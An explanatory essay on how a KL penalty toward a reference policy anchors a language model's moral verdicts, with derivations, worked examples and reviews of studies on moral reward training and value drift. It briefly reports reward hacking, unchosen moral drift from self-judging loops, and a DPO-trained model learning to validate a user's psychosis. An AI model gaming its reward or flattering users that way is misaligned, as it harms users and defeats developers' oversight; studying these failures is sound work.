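# KL regularization toward a reference policy as an anchor for AI moral judgments

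## What the penalty measures and how it acts on a moral verdict

KL regularization limits how much a language model changes during training. Developers keep an earlier version of the model, usually frozen, and subtract a penalty from the training score that grows as the new model's responses become less like those the earlier version would produce. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler, after the two mathematicians who introduced the measure of difference that the penalty uses. When the training concerns right and wrong, the earlier version serves as an anchor for the new model's moral judgments. The penalty measures differences in the probability of text, which affects how well the anchor works.

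A language model gives every possible response to a prompt a probability and then draws one. This rule for assigning probabilities is called a policy, and the reference policy is the earlier version of the model. Suppose a model is asked whether it is wrong to read a partner's private messages to find out about an affair, and it must answer in one word. If it gives "wrong" a probability of 0.90 and "permissible" a probability of 0.10, those two numbers are its moral verdict on the act. The verdict changes when the numbers change, even if "wrong" stays the more likely answer.

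Log-odds, the logarithm of one probability divided by the other, are the most convenient way to express a verdict. One measure in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), a study of 14 models, is the logarithm of the total probability of fourteen approving words, such as "permissible" and "justified", minus the logarithm of the total probability of fourteen disapproving words, such as "wrong" and "forbidden". In the example, the log-odds are log(0.90/0.10), or about 2.2, in favour of "wrong".

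### Why developers want an anchor

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that can already write. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses. In training on a reward, the model produces responses, something scores them, and the training procedure raises the probability of those that score well. A moral reward is a score for moral quality. It can come from people, a written rule, a second network that predicts what people would choose (a reward model), or an AI judge.

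The model can be its own judge. In a self-revising loop, it answers a moral question, critiques its answer and then revises it. The preference for the revision over the original supplies the reward for the next stage of training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) mentions a similar arrangement, in which a language model generates preference data for qualities such as harmlessness and people contribute only a written rubric. Prompts in *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrate what a moral critique contains, though not a reward built from it. The prompts call for an explanation of why a reply fails by one of six moral foundations, such as care, and how a revised reply respects it.

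Such a loop takes few resources to run, but it can reinforce the model's own mistakes. If the model is slightly too ready to excuse deception, its critiques probably will be too, so the reward will favour excuses and the next model may excuse more. This would be moral drift, a change in verdicts over training that nobody chose or endorsed. Nobody can read every verdict after every update, so developers want a default penalty on large changes.

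The KL penalty was developed for tasks other than moral judgment, beginning with music. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network on existing melodies, then rewarded it for following rules of music theory while penalizing divergence from a fixed copy of the original network. They combined the data with hand-written rules because neither was a perfect measure of success, and did the same for strings that encode drug-like molecules. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used the penalty when training a pretrained GPT-2 with 774 million parameters on people's choices among story continuations and summaries.

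Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to preserve some randomness in the output, keep the text coherent and on topic, and keep the policy within the range where the reward model's scores were meaningful. Staying within that range guards against reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on the training reward but does badly by the standard that reward was meant to represent. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, add that without any penalty the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, even if the reward is perfect.

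### The objective and its ideal solution

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard definition. For two distributions P and Q over the same responses y,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) ).

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from P, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each response is under P than under Q. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping P and Q generally changes it, so it is not a distance in the mathematical sense. Because nobody can sum over all possible texts, a program estimates the divergence by sampling a response from the model in training. It adds up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens (the word fragments from which models build text) under that model and under the reference, then subtracts the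 second total from the first.

Training then looks for the policy π that makes the following as large as possible, averaged over prompts x:

expected reward r(x,y) − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ).

The subtracted term is the KL penalty. Its strength, β, sets how much reward a departure from the reference must bring to be worthwhile. Unlike a KL budget, the penalty sets no hard limit on the total departure. Lambert describes it as the most popular regularizer in RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) as of 2026.

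The best possible policy has a simple form, and the derivation takes only a few lines. Fix one prompt. Write each reward r(y) as β·log exp(r(y)/β), which changes nothing, and merge it with the penalty. The objective becomes

−β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)] ).

The expression in square brackets is almost a probability distribution, except that its values do not sum to one. Divide it by its sum, Z, and call the result π*. The objective is now β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*). Since Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is never negative, the objective peaks where π equals π*:

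π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

By the same algebra, any policy π other than the optimal policy π* falls short of the best attainable value by exactly β·KL(π‖π*), as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states.

For a verdict with two possible answers, divide the formula for one by the formula for the other. Z cancels, and taking logarithms leaves

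new log-odds = reference log-odds + (difference in reward) / β.

That line fully describes how the penalty acts on a verdict, at least in the ideal case. The rewards matter only through their difference, so a judge that adds a full point to every answer to the prompt changes nothing. A lemma in Rafailov and colleagues' paper confirms this.

In the private messages example, the reference policy gives "wrong" a probability of 0.90, or log-odds of 2.2. Suppose the reward for "permissible" is 0.5 higher than the reward for "wrong", perhaps because of a critique that the original answer was too harsh. With β = 0.5, the log-odds of "wrong" fall by 1 and its probability falls from 0.90 to 0.77. With β = 0.1, the log-odds fall by 5 and the probability falls to 0.06.

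| β | Fall in log-odds for "wrong" | New probability of "wrong" | KL divergence (nats) | Penalty, β × KL | Rise in expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.027 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.77 | 0.073 | 0.037 | 0.066 |
| 0.23 | 2.2 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 0.06 | 1.96 | 0.20 | 0.42 |

At β = 0.1, the verdict has reversed, with a divergence of about 1.96 nats. The penalty is only 0.1 in reward per nat, so the reversal incurs a penalty of about 0.20 and gains 0.42 in reward. "Permissible" overtakes "wrong" near β = 0.23. That crossing is probably what matters most to a developer, but the penalty rises smoothly through it.

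The result also depends heavily on the reference's confidence. With the same reward gap and β = 0.1, the probability of "wrong" would fall from 0.99 to 0.40, but from 0.999 only to 0.87. So the anchor holds best where the reference was nearly certain, whether or not that certainty was justified. If the reference gives an answer zero probability, the ideal solution does too, whatever the answer's reward.

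The number β also means nothing apart from the scale of the reward, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their rewards to a variance of 1 under the original model, and for one summarization task they set β to 0.03. At that setting a gap of half a standard deviation multiplies the ideal odds by about 17 million. (How developers set β when they distrust the moral reward is a separate problem.)

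Real training only approximates π*. On a sentiment task with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap between their policies and the ideal one after two million sampled continuations, though longer training largely closed it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) qualitatively predicts a worse failure when β is small and the network cannot represent the ideal distribution. Optimization then tends, it argues, towards a policy concentrated on very few high-scoring outputs, which can remove most of the original variety the penalty was meant to preserve. For verdicts, this would mean that a weak anchor produces stock answers as well as altered ones.

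Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same ideal solution without a separate reward model and without sampling from the model during training. Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(x,y) = β·log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β·log Z(x). They then assume the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so Z cancels again. The result is a loss over pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Minimizing it raises the ratio of the model's probability to the reference's for the preferred response, relative to the same ratio for the rejected one. The reference is therefore part of the loss, and β has the same role as before. In the example, a reward gap of 0.5 corresponds to people choosing "permissible" over "wrong" 62 percent of the time. With that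 gap and β = 0.1, the ideal DPO policy answers "permissible" 94 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for the reference.

### The reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues interpret the ideal solution as an application of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given evidence. The reference is the prior, exp(r/β) is the weight of the evidence, and π* is the posterior. For the private messages, the prior odds are 9 to 1 in favor of "wrong". With β = 0.5, the reward multiplies the odds of "permissible" by 2.7, so the odds become 9 to 2.7. With β = 0.1, the factor is 148 and the odds become 9 to 148.

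The Bayesian reading is mathematically exact, but it makes the procedure look somewhat more like moral learning than it is. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the weight of a piece of evidence comes from a model of how the evidence arose, so a reliable witness counts for more than an unreliable one. Here the weight comes from β, a training setting, so the same critique of the same answer can count as a faint hint or as near-proof. The prior also doesn't have to reflect anything a person would call a moral belief, because it is just how often the earlier model produced certain words. Korbak and colleagues concede that their perspective gives limited guidance on choosing such settings. They also don't explain why expected reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the divergence in earlier experiments.

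The reading does help in one respect, by separating two kinds of failure. A developer may specify a bad target, such as by combining a sound reference with a biased judge, or may specify a good target and fail to reach it. Longer training helps in the second case, but in the first it brings the model closer to the bad target.

One may also doubt that a model's verdict on an act should vary at all. Variety is valuable in stories, but if an act is wrong, it is hard to see what anyone gains from a model that calls it permissible one time in ten. A developer who wants diversity or moral humility could reward it directly instead of hoping that closeness to the reference model will supply it. Korbak and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They grant that only the best output matters for some tasks, but reply that a full distribution lets people measure the model's uncertainty. That seems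 a fair reply for moral questions, provided the spread of the reference model's answers reflects real uncertainty about the question and not just noise in its training text.

### The two orders of the divergence

The usual penalty is KL(π‖π_ref), with the trained policy first. Putting the reference first gives a different quantity, KL(π_ref‖π), which penalizes a different kind of change. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on fine-tuning for scientific tasks and translation, explains the difference. KL(π‖π_ref) averages over the trained policy's responses, so it penalizes new behaviour, meaning responses that are unlikely under the reference. KL(π_ref‖π) averages over the reference's responses, so it penalizes the loss of old behaviour. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), which deals with mathematical reasoning, makes the same distinction.

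The size of the penalty depends on the order of the two policies in the KL divergence. Suppose training raises "wrong" from 0.90 to 0.999, so that the minority answer, "permissible", almost disappears. The usual penalty is 0.10 nats, and it would be only 0.105 if "permissible" disappeared completely. With the reference first, the penalty for the same change is 0.37 nats, and it grows without limit as "permissible" approaches zero. If training instead raises a verdict the old model almost never gave, such as "obligatory", from 0.001 to 0.5 and the others shrink in proportion, the penalty is 2.76 nats in the usual order and only 0.69 with the reference first.

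So the usual penalty is fairly good at preventing a model from adopting verdicts the reference model rarely gave, but it does little to stop the model from becoming more certain. If a developer wants the model to keep giving some weight to the other side of a contested question, as the reference model did, the penalty offers little protection.

Changing the order also changes the ideal solution. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a study of how models trained by reinforcement learning collapse onto a few strategies, derives the new solution, in which each answer's probability is β·π_ref/(λ − r), where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. This formula no longer contains an exponential. In the running example, the probability of "wrong" would be 0.68 instead of 0.77 with β = 0.5, and 0.18 instead of 0.06 with β = 0.1. An answer with a lower reward thus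 loses probability more slowly as β shrinks, though its probability still approaches zero.

For small changes, the direction of the KL divergence hardly matters. Yuan and colleagues show that the two directions agree to second order near the reference, and a move from 0.90 to 0.89 gives a penalty of about 0.0005 nats either way. Practitioners usually put the trained policy first, largely because reinforcement learning already samples from that policy, which makes the average easy to estimate.

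### What the formula leaves out

Treating the verdict as a one-word answer is a simplification, since models usually reply in paragraphs and the penalty covers every token. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning with noisy rewards, shows how the divergence splits when responses fall into two classes. The total is the divergence between the class probabilities, plus the divergence within each class, weighted by how often the trained policy's responses fall in that class. If the classes are "says wrong" and "says permissible", the first term measures the change in verdict and the second measures the change in wording.

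The verdict accounts for only a small part of the KL divergence. If the reference policy gives a verdict with probability 0.90, switching to the opposite verdict with certainty adds log 10, or 2.3 nats. Ziegler and colleagues let their policy move 10 nats from the original model to make 24-token story continuations more cheerful. Their task did not involve moral judgment, but it suggests that a divergence developers accept for a change of tone is more than large enough to allow a reversed verdict. Total KL alone would not show whether the tone or the verdict had changed.

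Rewarding a reply's wording can also shift its verdict. Suppose a judge scores the two verdicts equally but adds 0.5 to any reply with a gentle tone, and that 60 percent of the reference's "permissible" replies are gentle, against 20 percent of its "wrong" replies. With β = 0.1, the ideal solution raises the probability of every gentle reply, and the probability of "wrong" drops from 0.90 to 0.75 as a side effect. This is moral drift in the strict sense, and it occurs at the exact optimum of the objective, with the penalty working as designed.

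Reasons enter the formula only as more text. Suppose the earlier model explained half of its "wrong" verdicts by the breach of trust and the other half by the risk of getting caught. A new model that always cites the risk of getting caught diverges from it by only 0.69 nats within those replies, and its verdict is unchanged, though many people would say it had lost the moral point. If the models gave the same verdicts without reasons, the divergence would be zero. The formula also doesn't enforce consistent principles across cases. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) makes explicit in its proof that the objective splits into a separate problem for each prompt. In the ideal solution, then, no term requires a verdict on reading a partner's messages to agree with a verdict on reading a colleague's. Actual networks share parameters across prompts,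 so changes do spread from one case to another, but the formula does not specify where.

A model can stay close to ordinary text and still produce harmful output, as an accident at OpenAI showed. Ziegler and colleagues report a bug that flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so training optimized for negative sentiment while still pulling the model towards natural language. The researchers had told labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon produced nothing else, even from innocent openings. The output was fluent and, in the paper's words, "maximally bad". If the penalty had stopped keeping the text natural, the model would probably have produced gibberish, which is less harmful and easier to notice.

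The penalty is an average over a chosen set of prompts, normally the training set. It does not measure divergence on prompts outside that set, and a large change on a rare kind of prompt within it barely moves the average. Yuan and colleagues choose the prompts separately, measuring drift on a general set that need not match the task. Even then, two models with the same average divergence can perform very differently. Two of their ways of fine-tuning the model Qwen3-14B on translation ended at the same divergence from the reference, 0.08, but one raised the score for translating out of four pivot languages by 2.3 points and the other lowered it by 11.4.

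Small changes to a prompt can change a model's moral verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) made small edits to personal dilemmas and counted how often four models changed their verdicts. Retelling the story in the third person flipped 27.3 percent of verdicts. Adding that most people thought the narrator had overreacted flipped 11.6 percent, and adding an irrelevant sentence about unusually warm weather flipped 8.1 percent. The models changed their verdicts without any further training. These results suggest that a penalty that keeps a verdict stable on one version of a case may not keep it stable on another, even when a person would consider them the same case.

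## Training on moral rewards in the prisoner's dilemma

The one-word verdict simplifies most moral training, but it is close to what one experiment used. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained Gemma2-2b-it, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, to choose between two moves in the prisoner's dilemma. They scored each choice with an explicit moral rule rather than human ratings or a reward model. Each answer was two tokens long.

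### The game and the rewards

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The model's points come first in each cell:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Model defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns the model one extra point whatever the other player does, yet both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the iterated version, they play the game repeatedly. The main opponent played tit-for-tat, copying the model's previous move.

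The prompt did not name the game. It labelled cooperation "action1" and defection "action2", described the previous round, and asked which action would earn the highest possible score. So the prompt asked for selfish play even when the reward was moral.

The selfish reward was the model's own points. The deontological reward, named after ethical theories that judge acts by rules, was −3 for defecting against an opponent who had cooperated in the previous round and zero for any other legal move. The utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' points, which is 6 if both cooperate, 4 if one does and 2 if neither does, so cooperating always adds 2. A fourth reward combined the selfish and deontological rewards. Under all four, any output other than the two permitted labels scored −6.

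### The KL penalty and its purpose

Tennant and colleagues trained with a KL penalty, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They left the adaptive KL control in their software at its default settings. In their conference slides, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) give the starting coefficient, β, as 0.2. They also tried 0.1 and training without adaptive control, and kept the combination of settings that trained most stably. They did not report how the model's moral choices varied with β, so the experiment cannot show how much the anchor contributed.

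Adaptive control raises β when the measured divergence is above a target and lowers it when the divergence is below. The documentation for the software, Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, lists a default target of 6 and a horizon of 10,000, which governs how slowly β adjusts. A run of 1,000 episodes with five games each covers only half that horizon, so β probably stayed near 0.2. The target is high for such short answers, since a divergence of 6 nats lets a model always give an answer that the reference gave once in 400 tries. The anchor was also fairly weak relative to the rewards, which the researchers rescaled by their standard deviation. With β = 0.2, a reward gap of one standard deviation between two answers multiplies the optimal policy's odds of choosing the higher-reward one by about 150.

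The paper describes KL penalties in general as a way to preserve a model's other abilities, such as producing coherent language, by stopping it from moving too far from its original token distribution. This aim is different from protecting values.

In this experiment, the KL penalty had little language to protect. The reward already penalized illegal output, so once the model had learned to answer with a legal label, the KL penalty acted mainly on the moral choice. But the original model mostly failed to produce either label, so it had hardly any choice worth preserving, and the KL penalty partly pulled the trained model towards unusable answers. In about one in six early runs, the model never produced a legal label and training failed to converge. The researchers left those runs out of their analysis.

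### What the models learned

For the same reason, there is no useful rate of cooperation from before training. Tennant and colleagues plot the later rates over time and summarize them approximately. After training on the selfish reward, the model defected nearly 100 percent of the time, even though steady cooperation with tit-for-tat would have earned it 3 points a round instead of 1. After deontological training, it avoided defecting against a cooperator nearly 100 percent of the time. Utilitarian training led to mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat. With the combined reward, the model cooperated about half the time but still learned not to defect against a cooperator. When two models trained against each other, the utilitarian and combined rewards produced slightly more defection.

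The deontological model also came to prefer cooperation in general, which its reward did not encourage. After an opponent defected, both moves scored zero, so by the log-odds formula the reference's odds between them should have stayed the same. Unless the original model already leaned towards "action1", the preference probably spread from the prompts where cooperating did affect the reward, through the parameters that all the prompts share.

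Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on the same game and four others, against an opponent that moved at random. They relabelled the moves "action3" and "action4" so that the models could not simply repeat the labels from training. They measured moral regret, the gap between the highest moral reward available and the reward the model received.

The deontological models' regret, measured by their own rule, was very low in every game. They almost never defected against a cooperator, but they mostly defected after a defection, so the general preference for cooperation seen in training did not fully carry over. The utilitarian model cooperated almost every time, whatever the payoffs. In the game Defective Coordination, two cooperators earn 2 points between them and two defectors earn 8, so constant cooperation did badly by the standard the model was trained on. The researchers suggest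 that the model had learned a bias towards cooperating because mutual cooperation was the best outcome in the only game it had trained on.

The morally trained models may not have really learned to cooperate. When the researchers kept the original labels but swapped their meanings, each model went on choosing its usual label, so the selfish model looked very moral and the morally trained models looked worse. Reversing both the rows and the columns of the payoff table had a similar effect, even with the new labels. In a version about two flatmates and a dirty flat, with no numerical payoffs, choices were closer to random but still leaned the way each model had been trained.

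On the training prompts, a model that has learned to cooperate and a model that has learned to write "action1" give the same text the same probability, so a KL penalty cannot distinguish them. They differ only on prompts where the two habits lead to different answers.

Training on the game may also change moral judgments outside it. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, found that similar training lowered the accuracy of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2 from 78.0 to 66.5 percent on 200 items from ETHICS, a test of everyday moral judgment. The drop came from changed answers rather than garbled text. Two smaller models showed no such loss.

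### From selfish to moral rewards

In two further sets of runs, Tennant and colleagues trained the model on the selfish reward for 500 episodes, then on the deontological or the utilitarian reward for another 500. They call the second stage "unlearning", meaning that it changes the model's priorities rather than erasing its knowledge.

Cooperation rose after the switch to a moral reward but did not reach the level of the runs that used one throughout. The researchers suggest the shorter period of moral training as one cause. Another likely cause is that a model that nearly always defects rarely tries cooperating, so it rarely earns the reward for it.

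The paper reports that the corrected models played much like those trained only on moral rewards at test, but that every model whose training had included the selfish reward showed higher moral regret. One result may reflect the selfish first stage of training. On a prompt that gave only the opponent's last move and no payoffs, the model trained on selfish and then deontological rewards answered defection with defection more often than chance, as the purely selfish model did. The purely deontological model instead answered cooperation with cooperation more often than chance. The deontological rule allows retaliation, so answering defection with defection does not violate it.

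How to read these runs depends on which model was the reference after the switch. Tennant and colleagues do not name it, but their use of LoRA suggests it was the original model. LoRA freezes a model's original weights and trains a small added set called an adapter. In a copy of the trainer's code on Hugging Face, the trainer keeps no separate reference for such a model and instead uses the same model with its adapter switched off. PyTorch's documentation for *disable_adapter* describes the same technique for DPO.

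The original Gemma2-2b-it was probably the reference in both stages, because the selfish habits would have been in the adapter, and switching it off would restore the original model. This is an inference from how the software works, and it would be wrong if the researchers had merged the selfish adapter into the main weights before the second stage.

The choice of reference could have made a large difference. Suppose that the original model, when it gives a legal answer, splits evenly between the two moves, and that a moral reward favours cooperation by one standard deviation. With β = 0.2, the log-odds of cooperation rise by 5:

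| Reference policy | Cooperation under the reference | Cooperation under the ideal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model (assumed) | 50% | 99% |
| Selfish model | 1% | 60% |
| More strongly selfish model | 0.1% | 13% |

If the reference policy is selfish, the KL penalty increases as the trained policy moves towards cooperation. To overcome this penalty, the developer would need a larger moral reward or a smaller β.

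The reference was the original model, so near-certain defection was a departure from it, and the KL penalty probably helped the moral reward undo that defection. This makes the two-stage runs a fairly easy test of moral correction. They show that a moral reward can largely reverse selfish training when the reference model predates that training, but not whether it could do so when the reference model is already selfish. A developer who adopts the latest model as the reference before noticing that it has gone wrong would face this harder case.

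### Moral dilemmas in words

A matrix game represents a moral choice with only two action labels and four pairs of payoffs. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) applied moral rewards to written dilemmas instead, and tested whether a model trained on some of them would apply the same ethical theory to others. In one dilemma, a soldier faces a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. The dataset labels killing him as the utilitarian choice and refusing to kill him as the choice of both deontology and virtue ethics, which asks what an act shows about a person's character. An and Du generated the labels by prompting Claude Sonnet 4, another language model, to reason within each theory.

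The researchers started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, and first used SFT to teach it a format for written reasoning. They then trained a separate copy for each theory on 119 dilemmas on which the theories disagreed, and tested each copy on 50 other dilemmas. A choice that matched the target theory earned 3 points, a choice that didn't match lost 1, and an unclear answer lost 3. The model could earn up to 2 more points for using words associated with the theory. The test prompt mentioned no theory.

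| Target theory | Alignment score before | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontology | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 (no gain) |

The utilitarian model kept improving until training ended at step 150. The deontological model peaked at step 75 and then declined, and training towards virtue ethics only lowered the score. An and Du suggest that this further training was ineffective because the model already leaned towards virtue ethics. That initial leaning might explain a small gain, but it does not explain why the score fell.

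The researchers computed how often the model's choices matched each theory, then passed the three match rates through a softmax, a function that turns them into shares adding up to 1 and can magnify small differences. The scores are therefore not the percentage of dilemmas a model got right. Since match rates cannot exceed 1, the utilitarian result implies that the original model's lead for virtue ethics, 0.586 against 0.207, was at most about 25 percentage points in match rate. The table also shows the best score at any point in training, chosen on the same 50 dilemmas used for the test, which probably overstates the two successes.

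An and Du report the learning rate, the number of steps and several other settings, but no KL coefficient, so we can't tell from their results how a KL penalty affects verdicts on written dilemmas. If they used one, it did little to preserve the original balance between theories, because utilitarian training cut the score for virtue ethics from 0.586 to 0.022. A strong penalty is also a poor explanation for the failure with virtue ethics, since it would have kept the score near its starting point, and the score fell.

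## Tracking a model's stances through preference training

An and Du's results do not settle how a KL penalty affects written answers. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring this in *Value Drifts*. They followed language models through supervised fine-tuning and then preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. At each stage they recorded which side the models took on subjects such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty, and in some runs they varied the strength of the KL penalty. Most of their questions concern public policy rather than whether a particular act is wrong, so the results apply to moral verdicts only by analogy.

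### Measuring a stance

The questions come from PRISM, a set of 8,100 prompts written by people in 75 countries. Bhatia and colleagues used GPT-4o to rephrase the prompts as questions, sorted them by topic and kept 11 topics on which people's values clearly differ. After removing questions whose answers did not depend on values, they drew 50 for each topic, or 550 in all. One question is whether "we" should close the gates and stop immigration.

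Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. A model's stance on a topic is the average of these probabilities over all its answers, which gives three numbers that add up to 1. For example, an answer against closing the gates to immigrants counts as support for immigration. Drift is the change in one of the three numbers over a stage of training. A drift of +0.15 in support means that supportive answers became 15 percentage points more likely on average.

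The classifier seems fairly reliable on single answers. Two of the researchers checked 100 of its classifications and agreed with 92 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same label as GPT-4o for 93 percent of 25,000 answers.

### SFT decides what the anchor protects

Bhatia and colleagues started from four pretrained models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used supervised fine-tuning to train each model separately on WildChat, which contains real chatbot conversations, and Alpaca, which contains instructions and answers generated by a language model. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to teach values. The supervised fine-tuning objective has no penalty for diverging from the original model.

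The stances moved quickly, and the direction differed by dataset. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, training on WildChat raised the neutral share by 0.38 on immigration and 0.73 on abortion. Training on Alpaca raised it by only 0.01 and 0.10, and raised support by 0.15 on both topics. These shifts matched the leanings of the data, since 72 percent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 percent of the Alpaca examples were supportive. On most topics, the WildChat drift was essentially complete after 9 percent of training, which was probably the first point at which the researchers saved a copy of the model.

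The fine-tuned model becomes the reference policy for preference training, so the choice of SFT data determines what a KL penalty will later preserve. A developer who chooses chat logs to teach a model to be polite also chooses the anchor's moral positions, perhaps without examining them.

Larger models show a similar pattern in safety tests. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) compared versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that received only SFT after pretraining with the production models, which also went through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The two versions scored similarly on dilemmas about misaligned conduct, on refusals of harmful and harmless requests, and on a programming task that tempts a model to cheat. The researchers had not expected this result, and they warn against extending it to other model families.

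The comparison does not isolate a KL penalty, so it cannot show why the later stages changed so little. One reader of Google DeepMind's post suggested that the company's reinforcement learning for safety might be weak. Another asked how the models scored before SFT, since pretraining could account for much of the result. SFT also does not give developers easy control. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026), a follow-up from Google DeepMind, reports that removing examples with undesirable traits from the SFT data often works surprisingly poorly.

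### Ordinary preference data

Bhatia and colleagues next trained the fine-tuned models on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with about 61,000 pairs each. They compared PPO with a KL penalty, DPO, whose loss contains the reference policy, and SimPO (simple preference optimization), which has no reference policy. SimPO scores each response by its average log-probability per token and trains the model to score the preferred one higher by a set margin.

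The researchers conclude that this training caused "minimal to no" drift. That description fits the results on abortion, where no stance moved by more than 0.13 on UltraFeedback, better than those on climate change, where support for action rose by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO. Still, most of the changes were much smaller than those from WildChat.

Their explanation is that the preferred and rejected responses in these datasets seldom differ in values and differ mostly in length, tone and style. By the log-odds formula, if two stances earn the same reward, their odds stay the same as under the reference policy for any value of β. The reward creates almost no pressure to change stances, so the stability is little evidence of the penalty's strength. Some of the remaining drift may have come through style, if the better-written answers in the data also happened to be more supportive.

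Other preference data can change values considerably. Sun, Conmy and Engels (2026), in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, tracked Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, whose developers publish its training data and intermediate versions. Safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO. *Where Do LLM Values Come From*, a longer account of Olmo's training, describes a test of 43,960 queries, each setting two of 265 values against each other. The model's ranking of those values changed most in the second of its two SFT stages and in DPO, and least in the final reinforcement learning, which rewarded only answers a program could check. In one example, the model learned during DPO to validate a user's psychosis.

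This change was probably due in part to a change in how often Olmo refused requests, because the ideal response for many of the tested values is a refusal. Even so, DPO made the model less cautious despite using the SFT model as the reference in its loss. Sun and colleagues also predicted the changes in values from the preference data before any training, with a rank correlation of 0.74 (1 would be perfect). For a developer worried about moral drift, inspecting the preference data is therefore at least as useful as adjusting β.

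### Training on deliberately opposed answers

Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset of opposing responses to test whether the methods or the data kept stances stable. They gathered 9,453 prompts related to the 11 topics and had a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write one response in favour and one against for each. The supportive response was always preferred in one condition, and the opposing response in the other.

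The table gives the results for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model after SFT on WildChat. Each number is the drift in whichever stance was preferred in training.

| Topic | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
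| Death penalty | Support | 0.00 | +0.30 | −0.01 |
| Death penalty | Oppose | +0.14 | +0.81 | −0.01 |

PPO barely changed the model's support for immigration, which moved by 0.00 when training favoured support and by −0.02 when it favoured opposition. Results were similar for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model when PPO started from its WildChat-trained version, with changes of −0.04 and −0.01.

DPO changed the model's stances a lot. Bhatia and colleagues report that it amplifies stances the reference model already holds and moves only partway towards those it does not. Immigration fits this description, since opposition started low and rose by 0.46 without becoming dominant. (The paper's text labels that figure as support, but its results table shows a rise in opposition.) Abortion is an exception, because opposition rose by 0.90 and so must have gone from at most 10 percent of the model's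 answers to at least 90 percent, a complete reversal. On the death penalty, opposition rose by 0.81.

The researchers attribute the partial movement to the DPO loss, which they say gives the strongest signal when the reference model already assigns the preferred response a high probability. The formula does not support this. The trained policy and the reference are the same model when training begins, so every ratio in the loss equals 1 and every pair gets the same weight, however unlikely the preferred response is.

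Partial movement can also occur when training pulls equally hard in both directions. Suppose support starts at 0.30 and opposition at 0.05, and training adds 3 to the log-odds of whichever stance it prefers. Support rises to 0.90, but opposition reaches only 0.51. The reference still matters in this account, but as a starting point and not as a brake. (Whether a model stops partway matters most when the reference's own view is the mistake.)

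There is also reason to expect DPO to change the model's verdict on such data, because the same side wins every comparison. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to an infinite reward gap, and no finite β can preserve the original verdict against it. The loss keeps falling as the model's preference for the winning side grows, so the length of training and the learning rate largely determine how far the model shifts. Real moral feedback contains disagreement, which would keep the gap finite, but feedback from a single AI judge with a consistent bias might not contain any.

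### Did the reference hold the stances in place?

Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to the KL penalty. That is hard to infer from the table, because SimPO has no reference policy and can look just as steady. SimPO moved stances much less than DPO did, and hardly at all when training preferred opposition. On immigration and the death penalty, it moved opposition even less than PPO did.

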